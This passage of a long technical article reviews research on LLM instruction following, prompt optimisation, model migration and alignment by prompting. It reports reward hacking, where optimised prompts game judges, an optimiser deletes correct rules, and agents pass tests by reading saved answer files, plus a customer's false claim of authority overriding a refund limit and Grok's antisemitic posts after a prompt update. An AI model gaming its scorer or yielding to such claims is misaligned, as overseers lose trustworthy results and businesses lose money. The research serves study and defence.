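which is about 41 per cent at eight rules. The models obeyed all eight in 5.7 per cent of cases. Independent failures at that average rate would give less than 0.1 per cent, but this calculation treats every model and every rule as average, and most of the successes presumably came from strong models with easy rules. Failures on different rules were nearly independent, so rearranging the rules or separating troublesome pairs offers little.

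GPT-5.5 did best, but its success rate at following all the rules together fell below 50 per cent at seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below that level at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Planning the answer first made no difference. Letting the model correct itself, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the threshold by only one or two rules.

Another test gives much better results. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 given words, counting each word as an instruction. The best of 20 models included 68 per cent of the 500 words, and the models tended to favour words that came early in the list. Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI applications, repeated the test with models from 2026 and a much longer word list in *Models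 got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5 included 99 per cent of the words at up to 5,000, apart from one dip. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000 and sometimes refused to answer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750.

GPT-5.5 can handle 5,000 instructions in one test but struggles with seven in the other because the tests use different kinds of rules. An instruction to include the word "logistics" stays satisfied once the word appears, but a rule about sentence lengths or paragraph counts has to hold until the last word. Vasileva found that with each added rule, rules about structure lost twice as much of their original success rate as rules about words did, while yes-or-no decisions hardly suffered. Arize's advice that developers can now write very long instruction files is therefore safe only for simple instructions, such as including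 a particular word.

Mixed lists of rules remain difficult for recent models. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, between 10 and 160 rules on word counts, required and forbidden words, and exact openings and endings. At 80 rules, no model obeyed all of them in any answer. The models may still have followed most of the rules, since a model that obeys 95 per cent of its rules would get all 80 right only 1.7 per cent of the time. Moving the rules from the user's message to the system prompt helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

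How a developer checks answers can hide a model's failure to follow its prompt. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues that used ten instructions at once. A language model acting as judge passed 65.7 per cent of the answers, while a program passed 21.3 per cent.

The best remedy is to split a task with long instructions into smaller tasks with shorter ones, as *AGENTIF* (2025) recommends. In its set of instructions for real agents, the average instruction has 1,723 words and about 12 requirements, and models rarely follow the long ones perfectly. Better wording, training and stronger models help only if they make individual rules easier to obey. But small gains per rule add up, so raising the success rate per rule from 95 to 99 per cent raises the chance of obeying all 30 rules in a prompt from 21 to 74 per cent.

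The shop has an advantage over the laboratory here because a typical refund request involves three or four of the 30 rules its prompt may contain.

### Long prompts and the position of the instruction

A long prompt can reduce accuracy even when it contains few instructions, because a longer text dilutes attention. Models find the relevant passage more easily when it uses the same words as the question, because the query and the key then match closely. The test NoLiMa removes this help, so the model must find the passage by its meaning. According to Kutomanov's summary, 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens took the test, and at 32,000 tokens 11 of them scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 69.7 per cent. Older experiments also found that models use information best when it is at the beginning or end of a long input and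 worst when it is in the middle.

Newer models can recall facts accurately from longer prompts. Eliav generated a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could know the answers from training, and asked questions about excerpts of 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed nearly perfect up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then dropped sharply at a point that depended on how close the text came to the model's context limit. Near that limit, the models refused to answer in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, but they never made up a fact in 5,760 questions about facts that weren't in the text.

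Eliav also presented the same facts as plain text, prose, lists with headings, and tables. At 128,000 tokens, one model's score varied by 48 points depending on the format. The best format for one model was the worst for another, so no single format is best for every model. The more structured formats also took 22 to 37 per cent more tokens than plain text.

These questions only require the model to look up a fact. Applying a fact is harder when similar material surrounds it. In the *NovelAPIBench* experiments, success fell from 71.4 per cent with only the correct documentation to 51.0 per cent with five pieces fetched by a search step. The search sometimes missed the right function, but even when it found it, success was 6.4 points lower than with the correct documentation alone.

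Shortening an overlong prompt is the obvious fix and, for most deployers, the cheapest. Where the text can't be cut, repeating the instruction at the end often works. Kutomanov reports an experiment by Mittal in which models had to meet requirements on the form of an answer while also solving another task. As the requirements accumulated, the models met all of them much less often, but repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt brought the rate back to between 90 and 100 per cent in many cases. Stronger models can handle longer prompts before their performance declines. The shop's prompt of a few thousand tokens is far too short to cause this decline, unless the harness keeps adding order records and old messages.

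### When the deployer, the user and a document disagree

Markers in the prompt show where the system prompt, the user's message and any retrieved documents begin, but the attention formula doesn't give the deployer's system prompt priority. Developers have to train models to rank the sources, usually with the developer first, then the deployer, then the user. Training makes models tend to follow this ranking but can't guarantee that they will.

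*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tests what agents do when their memory contradicts their skill files. In one experiment, the researchers put a sentence at the top of the system prompt that gave the skill files absolute precedence. OpenAI's gpt-oss then followed the skill file in 100 per cent of conflicts over facts, 97 per cent over format and 100 per cent over procedure. With Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the sentence raised the rate from 39 to 65 per cent on format and from 77 to 92 per cent on permissions. The rate fell from 52 to 41 per cent on facts and from 48 to 36 per cent on procedure, though both drops could be chance. The researchers conclude that a declared order of precedence is "a bias, not a guarantee".

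Neumann and colleagues found several papers that agree. In some experiments, models followed a lower-ranking instruction more reliably than a higher-ranking one. Models also seem to follow priorities they learned in training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than priorities a deployer has invented. This would make a refund limit harder to enforce, because approving the refund is the helpful thing to do. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) also reports, from earlier work, that models respond to signs of authority or expertise more than to the formal ranking. A customer who writes "I'm the regional manager and I've approved this" may therefore get a refund above the limit set in the system prompt.

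Examples in a prompt can also compete with its instructions. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Camassa and Shiller showed that models can stop following an instruction after seeing examples that repeatedly contradict it, and copy the pattern in the examples instead. Standard ability scores were poor predictors of which models would do this, so choosing a stronger model does not reliably prevent it.

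Stating which instructions take precedence is worthwhile for a capable model but may not help a small one, which needs training. Removing contradictions from the prompt works better than ranking the conflicting instructions, but a deployer can't edit what customers write. If a shop receives 100 disputed refund requests a day and its assistant follows the refund limit in 97 per cent of them, three customers a day get money they shouldn't. The shop should enforce a rule like this in its payment system, by having it reject any refund over the limit.

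### Drift over a long conversation

People seldom state everything they want in their first message. Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving 15 models six kinds of task, either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several messages. Splitting up the instruction lowered performance by 39 per cent on average. Some of the drop was lost ability, but most was lost reliability, meaning that the same model did well in one conversation and badly in the next.

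One likely reason is that the model's own replies stay in its prompt. If it guesses a missing detail wrong, the guess remains there alongside the user's later correction. Laban and Hayashi observed that models don't recover after a wrong turn. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies in the interaction between user and model, because the models have the ability but misread what the user intends. They report a method that considerably reduces the loss in performance.

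Models also follow standing instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In the SEQUOR test, which Kutomanov describes, models had to follow requirements on style, language or format for 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11 per cent with a single requirement and by more than 38 per cent with several. Replacing a requirement halfway through restored accuracy to its original level, but it then fell faster. In another test, with conversations of up to 20 turns, the share of requirements that three models met fell from 81 to 64 per cent. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 percentage points on average, which suggests that much of the difficulty was finding requirements scattered through the conversation.

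Training can recover most of the performance a model loses when a task is spread over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher. One copy reads the complete task in a single message, another reads it over several turns, and training moves the second copy's answers towards the first's. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance in conversation, and kept most of their ability on single messages. Chen and colleagues chose this method because even the strongest models show the gap, so no better teacher was available.

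A deployer who rents a model can't train it this way but can recreate the conditions in which it follows the prompt well. The shop's software could collect the order number, the amount and the reason for the return, then send them in one message with the policy paragraph, in a fresh conversation. Rewording the policy would help much less, because the model follows the same wording well at the start of a conversation.

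### The same instruction in other words

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can have different tokens, which produce different activations in the model from the first layer on. In the Bayesian account, a prompt's style is also evidence about what kind of text should follow. Eliav cites a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only spacing, separators and capitalization shifted accuracy by up to 76 points on some models.

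Recent models are steadier, but changes to a prompt still lower their scores. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that rephrases each task, restructures its requirements or adds a distraction, and credits a model only if it solves every version. Scores fell by up to 61.8 per cent, and by 18.3 per cent for GPT-5, the steadiest model. Under such strict scoring, ordinary inconsistency could produce much of GPT-5's loss. A model that solves each of five versions 96 per cent of the time, whatever the wording, solves all five 82 per cent of the time.

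The text next to an instruction can matter as much as the instruction's wording. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* examines prompts that redefine a word and then use it in one more sentence. Whether the model applied the new meaning depended on how that sentence related to the definition. Adding a harmless-looking remark below a rule may therefore change how the model applies the rule.

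Rewording a prompt can fix a particular failure, but its writer can't predict which wording will work better without testing. The shop could write its refund limit in four or five ways, run the same refund requests through each, and keep a version that does well. If the results differ widely between versions, the model may be too weak for the task, and a stronger model is a more lasting fix than the best-performing wording.

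### A field test: instruction files for coding agents

Programmers use prompts to adapt agents every day. Many software projects now contain a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that describes how the project works, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. A coding agent loads the file at the start of each session. Model and agent developers recommend this practice.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tests whether AGENTS.md files help several agents with real programming tasks. The agents followed the files well, with little of the ignoring or misapplying that this section describes. They tested their work more thoroughly and explored more of the project, but the files did not significantly improve the share of tasks they completed.

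This is probably because an agent can find most of this information by reading the code. With an unfamiliar function, however, the model has no source other than the documentation, and providing it in the *NovelAPIBench* experiments raised the success rate from almost zero to seven tasks in ten. An instruction file should therefore help most when it contains what the code doesn't show, such as a decision the team made in a meeting.

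Context files may still save time and tokens. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which agents based on OpenAI's Codex used less of both with such files, though that study did not control how the text reached the agent. The newer study compares giving the agent no file, the whole file in every session, and a hint that lets it look up pages when it needs them. The hint keeps the prompt short but relies on the agent recognising that it lacks information. As Cipollone and colleagues point out, a model that doesn't know a function has changed has no reason to look it up.

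## Why does an optimised prompt stop working on new tasks or a new model?

A shop that writes its refund limit in five ways, tests them all and keeps the best is optimising a prompt, and the winner's test score will be too high. Suppose all five wordings handle 80 per cent of requests correctly, and the shop tests each on its own set of 50 requests. Chance alone spreads the scores by several points, so the best of the five scores will average about 86 per cent. In live use, the winning wording will still handle only 80 per cent of requests correctly.

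An automatic search such as GEPA tries many wordings, writing each one after seeing where an earlier one failed. It can therefore overfit to accidental features of its example tasks, of the program that scores the answers, or of the model that produces them. This overfitting explains most cases in which an optimised prompt performs worse than expected after the tasks or model change.

### Gains that shrink on new questions

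In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on tests of law, general knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and privacy. GPT-5 received results from a validation set of 14 to 32 questions but never received the test questions. In the 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on the test, so the test gain was about a third smaller. Validation accuracy rose in 12 runs, but in three of those the test score fell by one question.

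An optimised prompt sometimes does no better than the original on new questions. Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026), in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o mini revise its own prompts for six kinds of task, using 100, 200 or 300 examples. The revised prompts averaged 74.0 to 74.3 per cent on held-out questions, compared with 74.5 for the plain starting prompts. Fetching the five most similar examples for each question from the pool of 300 gave 78.3 per cent. Using more examples to revise the prompts didn't help, though a stronger model might have written better revisions.

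An average can also hide a lot of movement. Mitra and Mahmud call a question that goes from wrong to right a recovery, and one that goes from right to wrong a regression. If R is the number of recoveries and G the number of regressions, then

net change = R − G, and churn = R + G

The table shows what happened on the test questions in five of their nine set-ups.

| Test and model | Questions | Recoveries | Regressions | Net change | Churn |
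|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay law, GPT-4o mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 17 |
| Hearsay law, GPT-4.1 mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 13 |
| Instruction following, GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 14 |
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 10 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 54 |

If a new prompt made no difference, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a recovery or a regression. A split at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would then occur about 1.3 per cent of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 31 to 23 about a third of the time. So the gain on general knowledge could easily be luck. Some of the changes are also noise, because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

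Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 which answers its last prompt edit had fixed or broken. On the hearsay questions, this cut churn from 5.2 to 3.1 examples per round, but test accuracy fell by more than five points with or without the information.

### Edits that suit one kind of task

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for the kinds of edit that cause gains and losses in performance. They collected prompt revisions from three optimisers, five models and 11 tests, and had GPT-4o rate every prompt on 12 features, such as clarity and redundancy. They then compared revisions that raised a feature with revisions that didn't, adjusting for the state of the prompt before the edit.

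On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, revisions that added redundant or irrelevant material gained about 6 points less than other revisions, and revisions that told the model to monitor its own reasoning gained about 6 points more. These were the two solid results. On common-sense questions, redundant material was associated with slightly better results, so a prompt search on those questions might keep padding that would hurt performance on tasks with many steps.

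Gong and Wen's other findings are weaker than they look. They tested 60 combinations of feature and task, of which 11 passed the usual threshold for significance, and about three would have passed by chance. Only the two findings above remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Their finding that complicated instructions hurt performance on mathematics did not, and the models already answered 97 per cent of those questions correctly, which left little room for improvement. Optimisers also tend to add instructions after a failure, so complicated instructions may partly be a result of poor performance.

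An optimised prompt may not help even on a closely related task. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for solving chess puzzles. Three models that improved on the puzzles then played short games against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but the quality of their moves didn't improve significantly. Unlike most positions in a game, a puzzle always has a winning move to find.

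### Does the task give the search a signal?

A search can only find a better prompt if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, work out when it can. Suppose a search tries N system prompts on one question and takes M answers from each. If pₙ is the true success rate with prompt n and p̄ is the average of these rates, the variance the search can expect among the measured scores is

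(N − 1)/N² · Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σₙ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is noise from the randomness in the model's answers. The second is the signal, the real differences between prompts. If half of 16 prompts have a success rate of 40 per cent and the other half 60 per cent, the signal is 0.01. With one answer per prompt, the noise is 0.225, more than 20 times the signal. With 32 answers per prompt, it falls to 0.007.

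Gao and colleagues measured the signal and the noise for Qwen3-4B. On IFBench, which tests whether answers follow exact rules about their form, the signal was much larger than the noise. On competition mathematics the noise was larger, and a prompt search over all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME contest brought no improvement.

Optimising the prompt on fewer problems worked better. Suppose prompt A solves an algebra problem 80 per cent of the time and a geometry problem 20 per cent, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 60 percentage points on each problem but have the same average score. Averaging over more problems hides more of these differences. This hardly matters on IFBench, because a prompt that helps with one instruction tends to help with the others.

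The method p1 therefore keeps only the questions on which the candidate prompts differ most, by default two. A prompt that Gao and colleagues optimised on two AIME problems improved Qwen3-4B on other reasoning tests, and also improved the larger Qwen3-30B. The search apparently found a general way of working through problems, even though two questions are very easy to overfit. Only the tests on other questions could have shown this. Choosing the two questions takes a lot of computing. To measure the variances on AIME, Gao and colleagues generated 61,440 answers, 128 for each of 16 prompts on each of 30 problems.

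The shop's refund limit resembles IFBench, because stating the rule more clearly helps with nearly every request. Goodwill refunds are more like AIME, because wording that makes the assistant generous to a loyal customer can also make it generous to one who keeps asking.

### Prompts that exploit the scorer

Suppose the shop scores prompts by its new target, the share of customers who don't write again within seven days. A search could find that replies score highest when they end with "This case is closed and we do not read further replies," even though that makes the service worse. This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score through a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task better.

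Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports several real cases from months of running prompt optimisers on contract review and similar work, with language models as judges:

- One judge favoured certain technical terms in an agent's explanations. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt to open every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent was no better at finding defects.
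- A data error had labelled a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly objected, the judge marked it wrong, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.
- An optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. Because the human scores were mostly close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the broken prompt won.

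When an optimised prompt exploits a faulty reward, a person can at least read the prompt to look for the exploit. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, built three tasks with faulty rewards and ran both GEPA and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-30B. In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI. When a GEPA prompt made the model exploit the fault often, the prompt usually stated the exploit in plain words. Models that learned the exploit through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning.

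Biddulph and Carroll then told a language model which exploit to look for and had it delete the offending lines. The faulty score fell, as it should, while the true quality of the answers rose. This is harder for a deployer who doesn't know the exploit. An optimised prompt also won't describe a fault that the model already has. In an early version of one task, the model rarely criticised its own answers under any prompt, so the search would have gained little by adding an instruction against self-criticism. In rare cases, a prompt caused the exploit indirectly, without describing it.

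*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that prompting is not safer in general just because it changes a model less than training does. The paper compares weight updates, prompts, and selection, which means drawing several answers and returning the one the scorer rates highest. It illustrates the argument with a small calculation that uses five possible answers and no actual language model. Average true quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the scorer overrates bad answers that the model rarely gives, selection first raises quality to 0.68, then lowers it to 0.10 as it increasingly picks the most overrated answers. A restricted method that stands in for prompting ends at 0.60. But when the scorer overrates a bad answer that the model already gives half the time, the restricted method ends at 0.04.

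The choice between selection, prompts and weight updates depends on where the scorer goes wrong and what has to change. Wahi recommends selection when the model already produces good answers often and the scorer can recognise them. Prompts suit changes that fit into a reusable instruction, because people can inspect the text and undo an edit. Weight updates suit behaviour that prompts can't reliably produce, or that has to hold across many kinds of input, but they are harder to inspect. If the methods are combined and a prompt makes an exploit more common, selection can favour it further, and training on the selected answers then builds it into the weights.

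### The same prompt on another model

Lesort and colleagues also tested their optimised chess prompts, unchanged, on other models. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt optimised for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had produced the largest gain on its own model, but it lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. Solved examples made up nearly four-fifths of that model's winning prompts. A prompt optimised for Jev 1.13, a weak player that only chooses from a list of legal moves, improved all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points. A large gain on one model is therefore a poor guide to how well a prompt will work on others.

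Most deployers meet this problem when a supplier retires a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied 5,139 code changes in public software projects that mentioned moving away from a retired model. Where the old model had shut down by the time of the study, an estimated 82 per cent of the moves came after the shutdown date. Only 8 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a change to a prompt and 4.5 per cent mentioned a set of tests, so most developers seem to have changed the model's name without revising the prompt or testing the result. Descriptions of code changes leave things out, though, and many of these projects may have had few users.

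Developers were late less often when they had more notice. Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and 89 per cent of the moves away from its models were late. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, and only about 13 per cent of those moves were late. Applications that rely on prompts usually need little work to move, with a median of six added lines, compared with 693 for the 62 applications that used fine-tuned models.

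A better model can still get some answers wrong that the old one got right. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* cites a 2024 study of updates to hosted models that detect toxic comments. In 87.9 per cent of the cases where overall accuracy improved, some previously correct predictions became wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these "negative flips" and offers no general way to predict them. The prompt affects how many occur. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), where models judged how well documents matched a search query, one of two standard prompts led to many more regressions than the other in nearly every family of models.

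### Should the deployer rewrite the prompt?

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) say in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that suppliers usually publish prompting advice for each model. Their company, Verint, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month, so they tried the existing prompt, almost unchanged, on other models. Seven of the ten set-ups whose accuracy they compared were measurably better than the old model on both test sets. They had already ruled out two other models that couldn't keep to the required XML format. A third model had the same problem, but adding examples of the format to the prompt fixed it.

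They then tried to improve the prompt for one replacement model, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, by following Amazon's advice by hand, using its automatic rewriting tool, and running the optimiser MIPROv2. None of these gave a clear gain. MIPROv2 raised accuracy by 6.6 points on Verint's own questions, but the model declined to answer those questions three times as often, and MIPROv2 probably lowered accuracy on a public test. The test sets were small, so modest improvements could have gone unnoticed.

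Other prompts have needed more work to move to a new model. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that newer models required more structured prompts for Tursio, a data application, and that these prompts grew from a few lines to a page. The type of prompt may explain the difference. A plain instruction probably transfers better between models than a collection of one model's solved examples, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

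When the prompt does need rewriting, *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) warns that a search based only on the new model's mistakes can quickly overwrite instructions that still matter. Its method starts from the old prompt and also uses the cases that still work, to help preserve what made them work.

An agent's saved notes have to move too. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) measures how well they do so with

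(score with inherited notes − chance) / (score with its own notes − chance)

Suppose guessing scores 25 per cent, and the new model scores 85 per cent with notes it wrote itself and 70 per cent with the old model's notes. The old notes then give 45/60, or 0.75, of the gain over guessing that the new model gets from its own notes. Rewriting the old notes can't restore evidence that they left out, so a deployer should keep the original records as well.

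### Weights that depend on one wording

A model can also come to depend on the prompt layout it was trained with. In an early experiment reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to do household tasks in a text game. Every prompt gave the goal, the possible actions and a description of the scene in the same layout. After training, two of the models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time with that layout, up from at most 45 per cent. Their success dropped markedly when the researchers reordered the same information, put it between tags or wrote it as ordinary prose.

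To address this, Aissi and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar, whatever the prompt's layout, and those of different situations less similar. This made the models more reliable on new wordings. The models had at most a few billion parameters, apart from one with 7 billion, and today's models have seen far more varied prompts. Still, a team that trains an adapter with one system prompt should test it again after each edit to that prompt. The same applies to Fast-Slow Training, where the prompt and the weights develop together.

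### Checks before release

Each of these failures needs its own test.

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| The prompt fits only its examples | Set some cases aside before the search, score only the first and last prompts on them, and count regressions |
| The task gives no signal | Run a few prompts several times each, and see whether they differ from one another more than from themselves |
| The prompt exploits the scorer | Read the prompt, delete suspicious lines, and have people grade a sample of answers |
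| The new model breaks old answers | Run both models on the same cases with the same prompt, and check format and refusals as well as accuracy |
| An adapter depends on one wording | Repeat its tests with the prompt reordered and reworded |

Wahi adds a trap for cheating, a test case whose official answer is so wrong that no honest agent would give it. The idea came from an error in a set of 47 contract cases, where one official answer treated a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation. Agents that scored 100 per cent had passed this case because they had found saved files containing the answers. Without access to files, the same agent scored 68.1 per cent.

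Enough cases have to be set aside to test whether a gain is real. In Wahi's largest set, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the optimiser could use and by 10.5 on the 19 it couldn't, which is reasonable evidence of a real gain. The smaller sets had only four to eight cases set aside, so a single answer moved the result by 12 to 25 points. With fewer than 20 cases in total, Wahi sets none aside and relies on mechanical checks and a second model's review of each edit.

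## Can a prompt replace alignment training?

The prompts discussed so far all adapt models that already behave like assistants. The shop's refund assistant answers the question it receives, stays polite and refuses to help with crimes because its developer trained it to, in the part of post-training called alignment training. If a prompt could replace this training, a company could build an assistant from a model that has only been pre-trained. It could also correct a misbehaving model the same day, instead of waiting for the supplier to release new weights.

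### An assistant made from three examples

A base model is a model that has had only pre-training. When asked a question, it may repeat the question, make up more questions or add background, since all of these are plausible ways to continue the text. In 2023 developers usually fixed this with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning based on people's preferences.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced both steps with a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL. The prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three questions with model answers. Most of the answers engage with the question, list the main points and end with a friendly summary. One question is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. In the answer, the assistant comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and makes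 constructive suggestions.

The idea came from comparing base models with their tuned versions. Lin and colleagues had the tuned model write an answer, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. The other tokens were mostly words that set the style or expressed caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The researchers took this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that pre-training supplies the knowledge and tuning mainly teaches a way of presenting it.

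The comparison understates the effect of tuning. The chat model's answers averaged 247 words, or about 330 tokens, so 7.8 per cent of an average answer is about 26 tokens. If one of those is the "cannot" that begins a refusal, it decides the whole answer. The base model was also given the text the tuned model had written so far, so it never had to choose the direction of the answer itself.

The main test used 1,000 requests from existing collections, 200 of them harmful. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ChatGPT scored answers to the harmful ones for safety.

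| Base model | Average, URIAL prompt | Average, tuned version | Safety, URIAL prompt | Safety, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 | 4.92 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With only a bare question template, the two Llama models averaged 2.90 and 3.33, so the prompt made a large difference. People who compared pairs of answers agreed with the model judges 87.8 per cent of the time. Tuning also made some answers worse. The tuned Mistral model wrongly denied that Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the prompted base model got this right, and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.

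The safety scores are the most impressive result, but they also show how fragile alignment by prompt is. Llama-2-70B scored 1.50 for safety with the bare template and 4.96 with URIAL, so its safe behaviour depended on a page-long prompt. The harmful requests came from older collections, so the test included no attacks written to get round this prompt. Lin and colleagues advise against replacing tuning everywhere, and say it may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

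### Follow-up questions and stronger models

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on more base models, including the GPT-4 base model, which they could use through an OpenAI programme for researchers. They used MT-Bench, an established test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and a judge scores each answer out of 10.

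| Base model | First answer, URIAL prompt | First answer, tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL prompt | Follow-up, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B, version 0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first answers, the prompt matched tuning only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested, and not for the newer models, which they hadn't. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the tuned 70-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 7.20 to 8.74, while the prompted base model's fell from 7.11 to 6.40. Alignment training had improved in the meantime, but the same three examples did not work better on the newer base model.

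The follow-up answers are probably weak because all three examples in the prompt stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added examples with a follow-up, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, still a point below the tuned version.

Zhao and colleagues also looked at what made URIAL work. Part of its performance came from the settings for generating text, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. With the settings from the original study, the Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with the full prompt. The written rules about honesty and harmlessness did not significantly change the scores. The examples did improve them, but the answers had to match their questions. When the researchers used six examples and paired each question with another question's answer, Llama-3.1-8B's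 score fell to 2.13.

Adding random examples from a high-quality collection raised the scores, which levelled off at about 10 to 30 examples. Choosing the examples carefully was more efficient. One additional example, picked by testing 100 candidates, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61.

Finally, the researchers trained the weights on the same examples they had put in the prompt. On first answers, the two methods did equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama, the prompt was better with 3 to 30 examples, and training needed at least 2,000 to match the prompt's best score. On follow-ups, training was clearly better for both models, although none of the training examples contained a follow-up. Prompted models got worse at follow-ups with more examples, and eventually did worse than the base model with no examples. They seem to have copied the form of the examples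 too closely.

MT-Bench doesn't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so these results aren't evidence against URIAL's safety scores. But the earlier experiments with GPT-4o mini and gpt-oss-safeguard suggest that written safety rules aren't enough without some training.

### A few lines in Grok's prompt

Deployed products usually add a prompt to a model that has had alignment training, and a badly chosen prompt can undo some of that training. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. In its public apology, xAI traced the posts to an update late on July 7 that had accidentally restored old instructions. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X about 16 hours after the update.

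xAI experimented with the instructions and identified the lines responsible. The lines instructed Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engagement above its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce any leanings already in a thread, including hate speech.

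An instruction to match the tone of a conversation is harmless in many settings, but on X it led Grok to base its behavior on strangers' posts. A reviewer who read only the system prompt could easily have missed this problem, because the damage depended on text that arrived later. Testing the edited prompt on the worst conversations the product has already seen, as well as on typical ones, can help catch such problems.

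The case shows that a few sentences in a prompt can change a frozen model's alignment overnight. The repair was equally quick, because removing the lines required no new weights. The weights may still have contributed to the failure. A model with more robust training might have matched the tone of a hostile thread without adopting its opinions, and xAI's account does not compare Grok with other models given the same lines.

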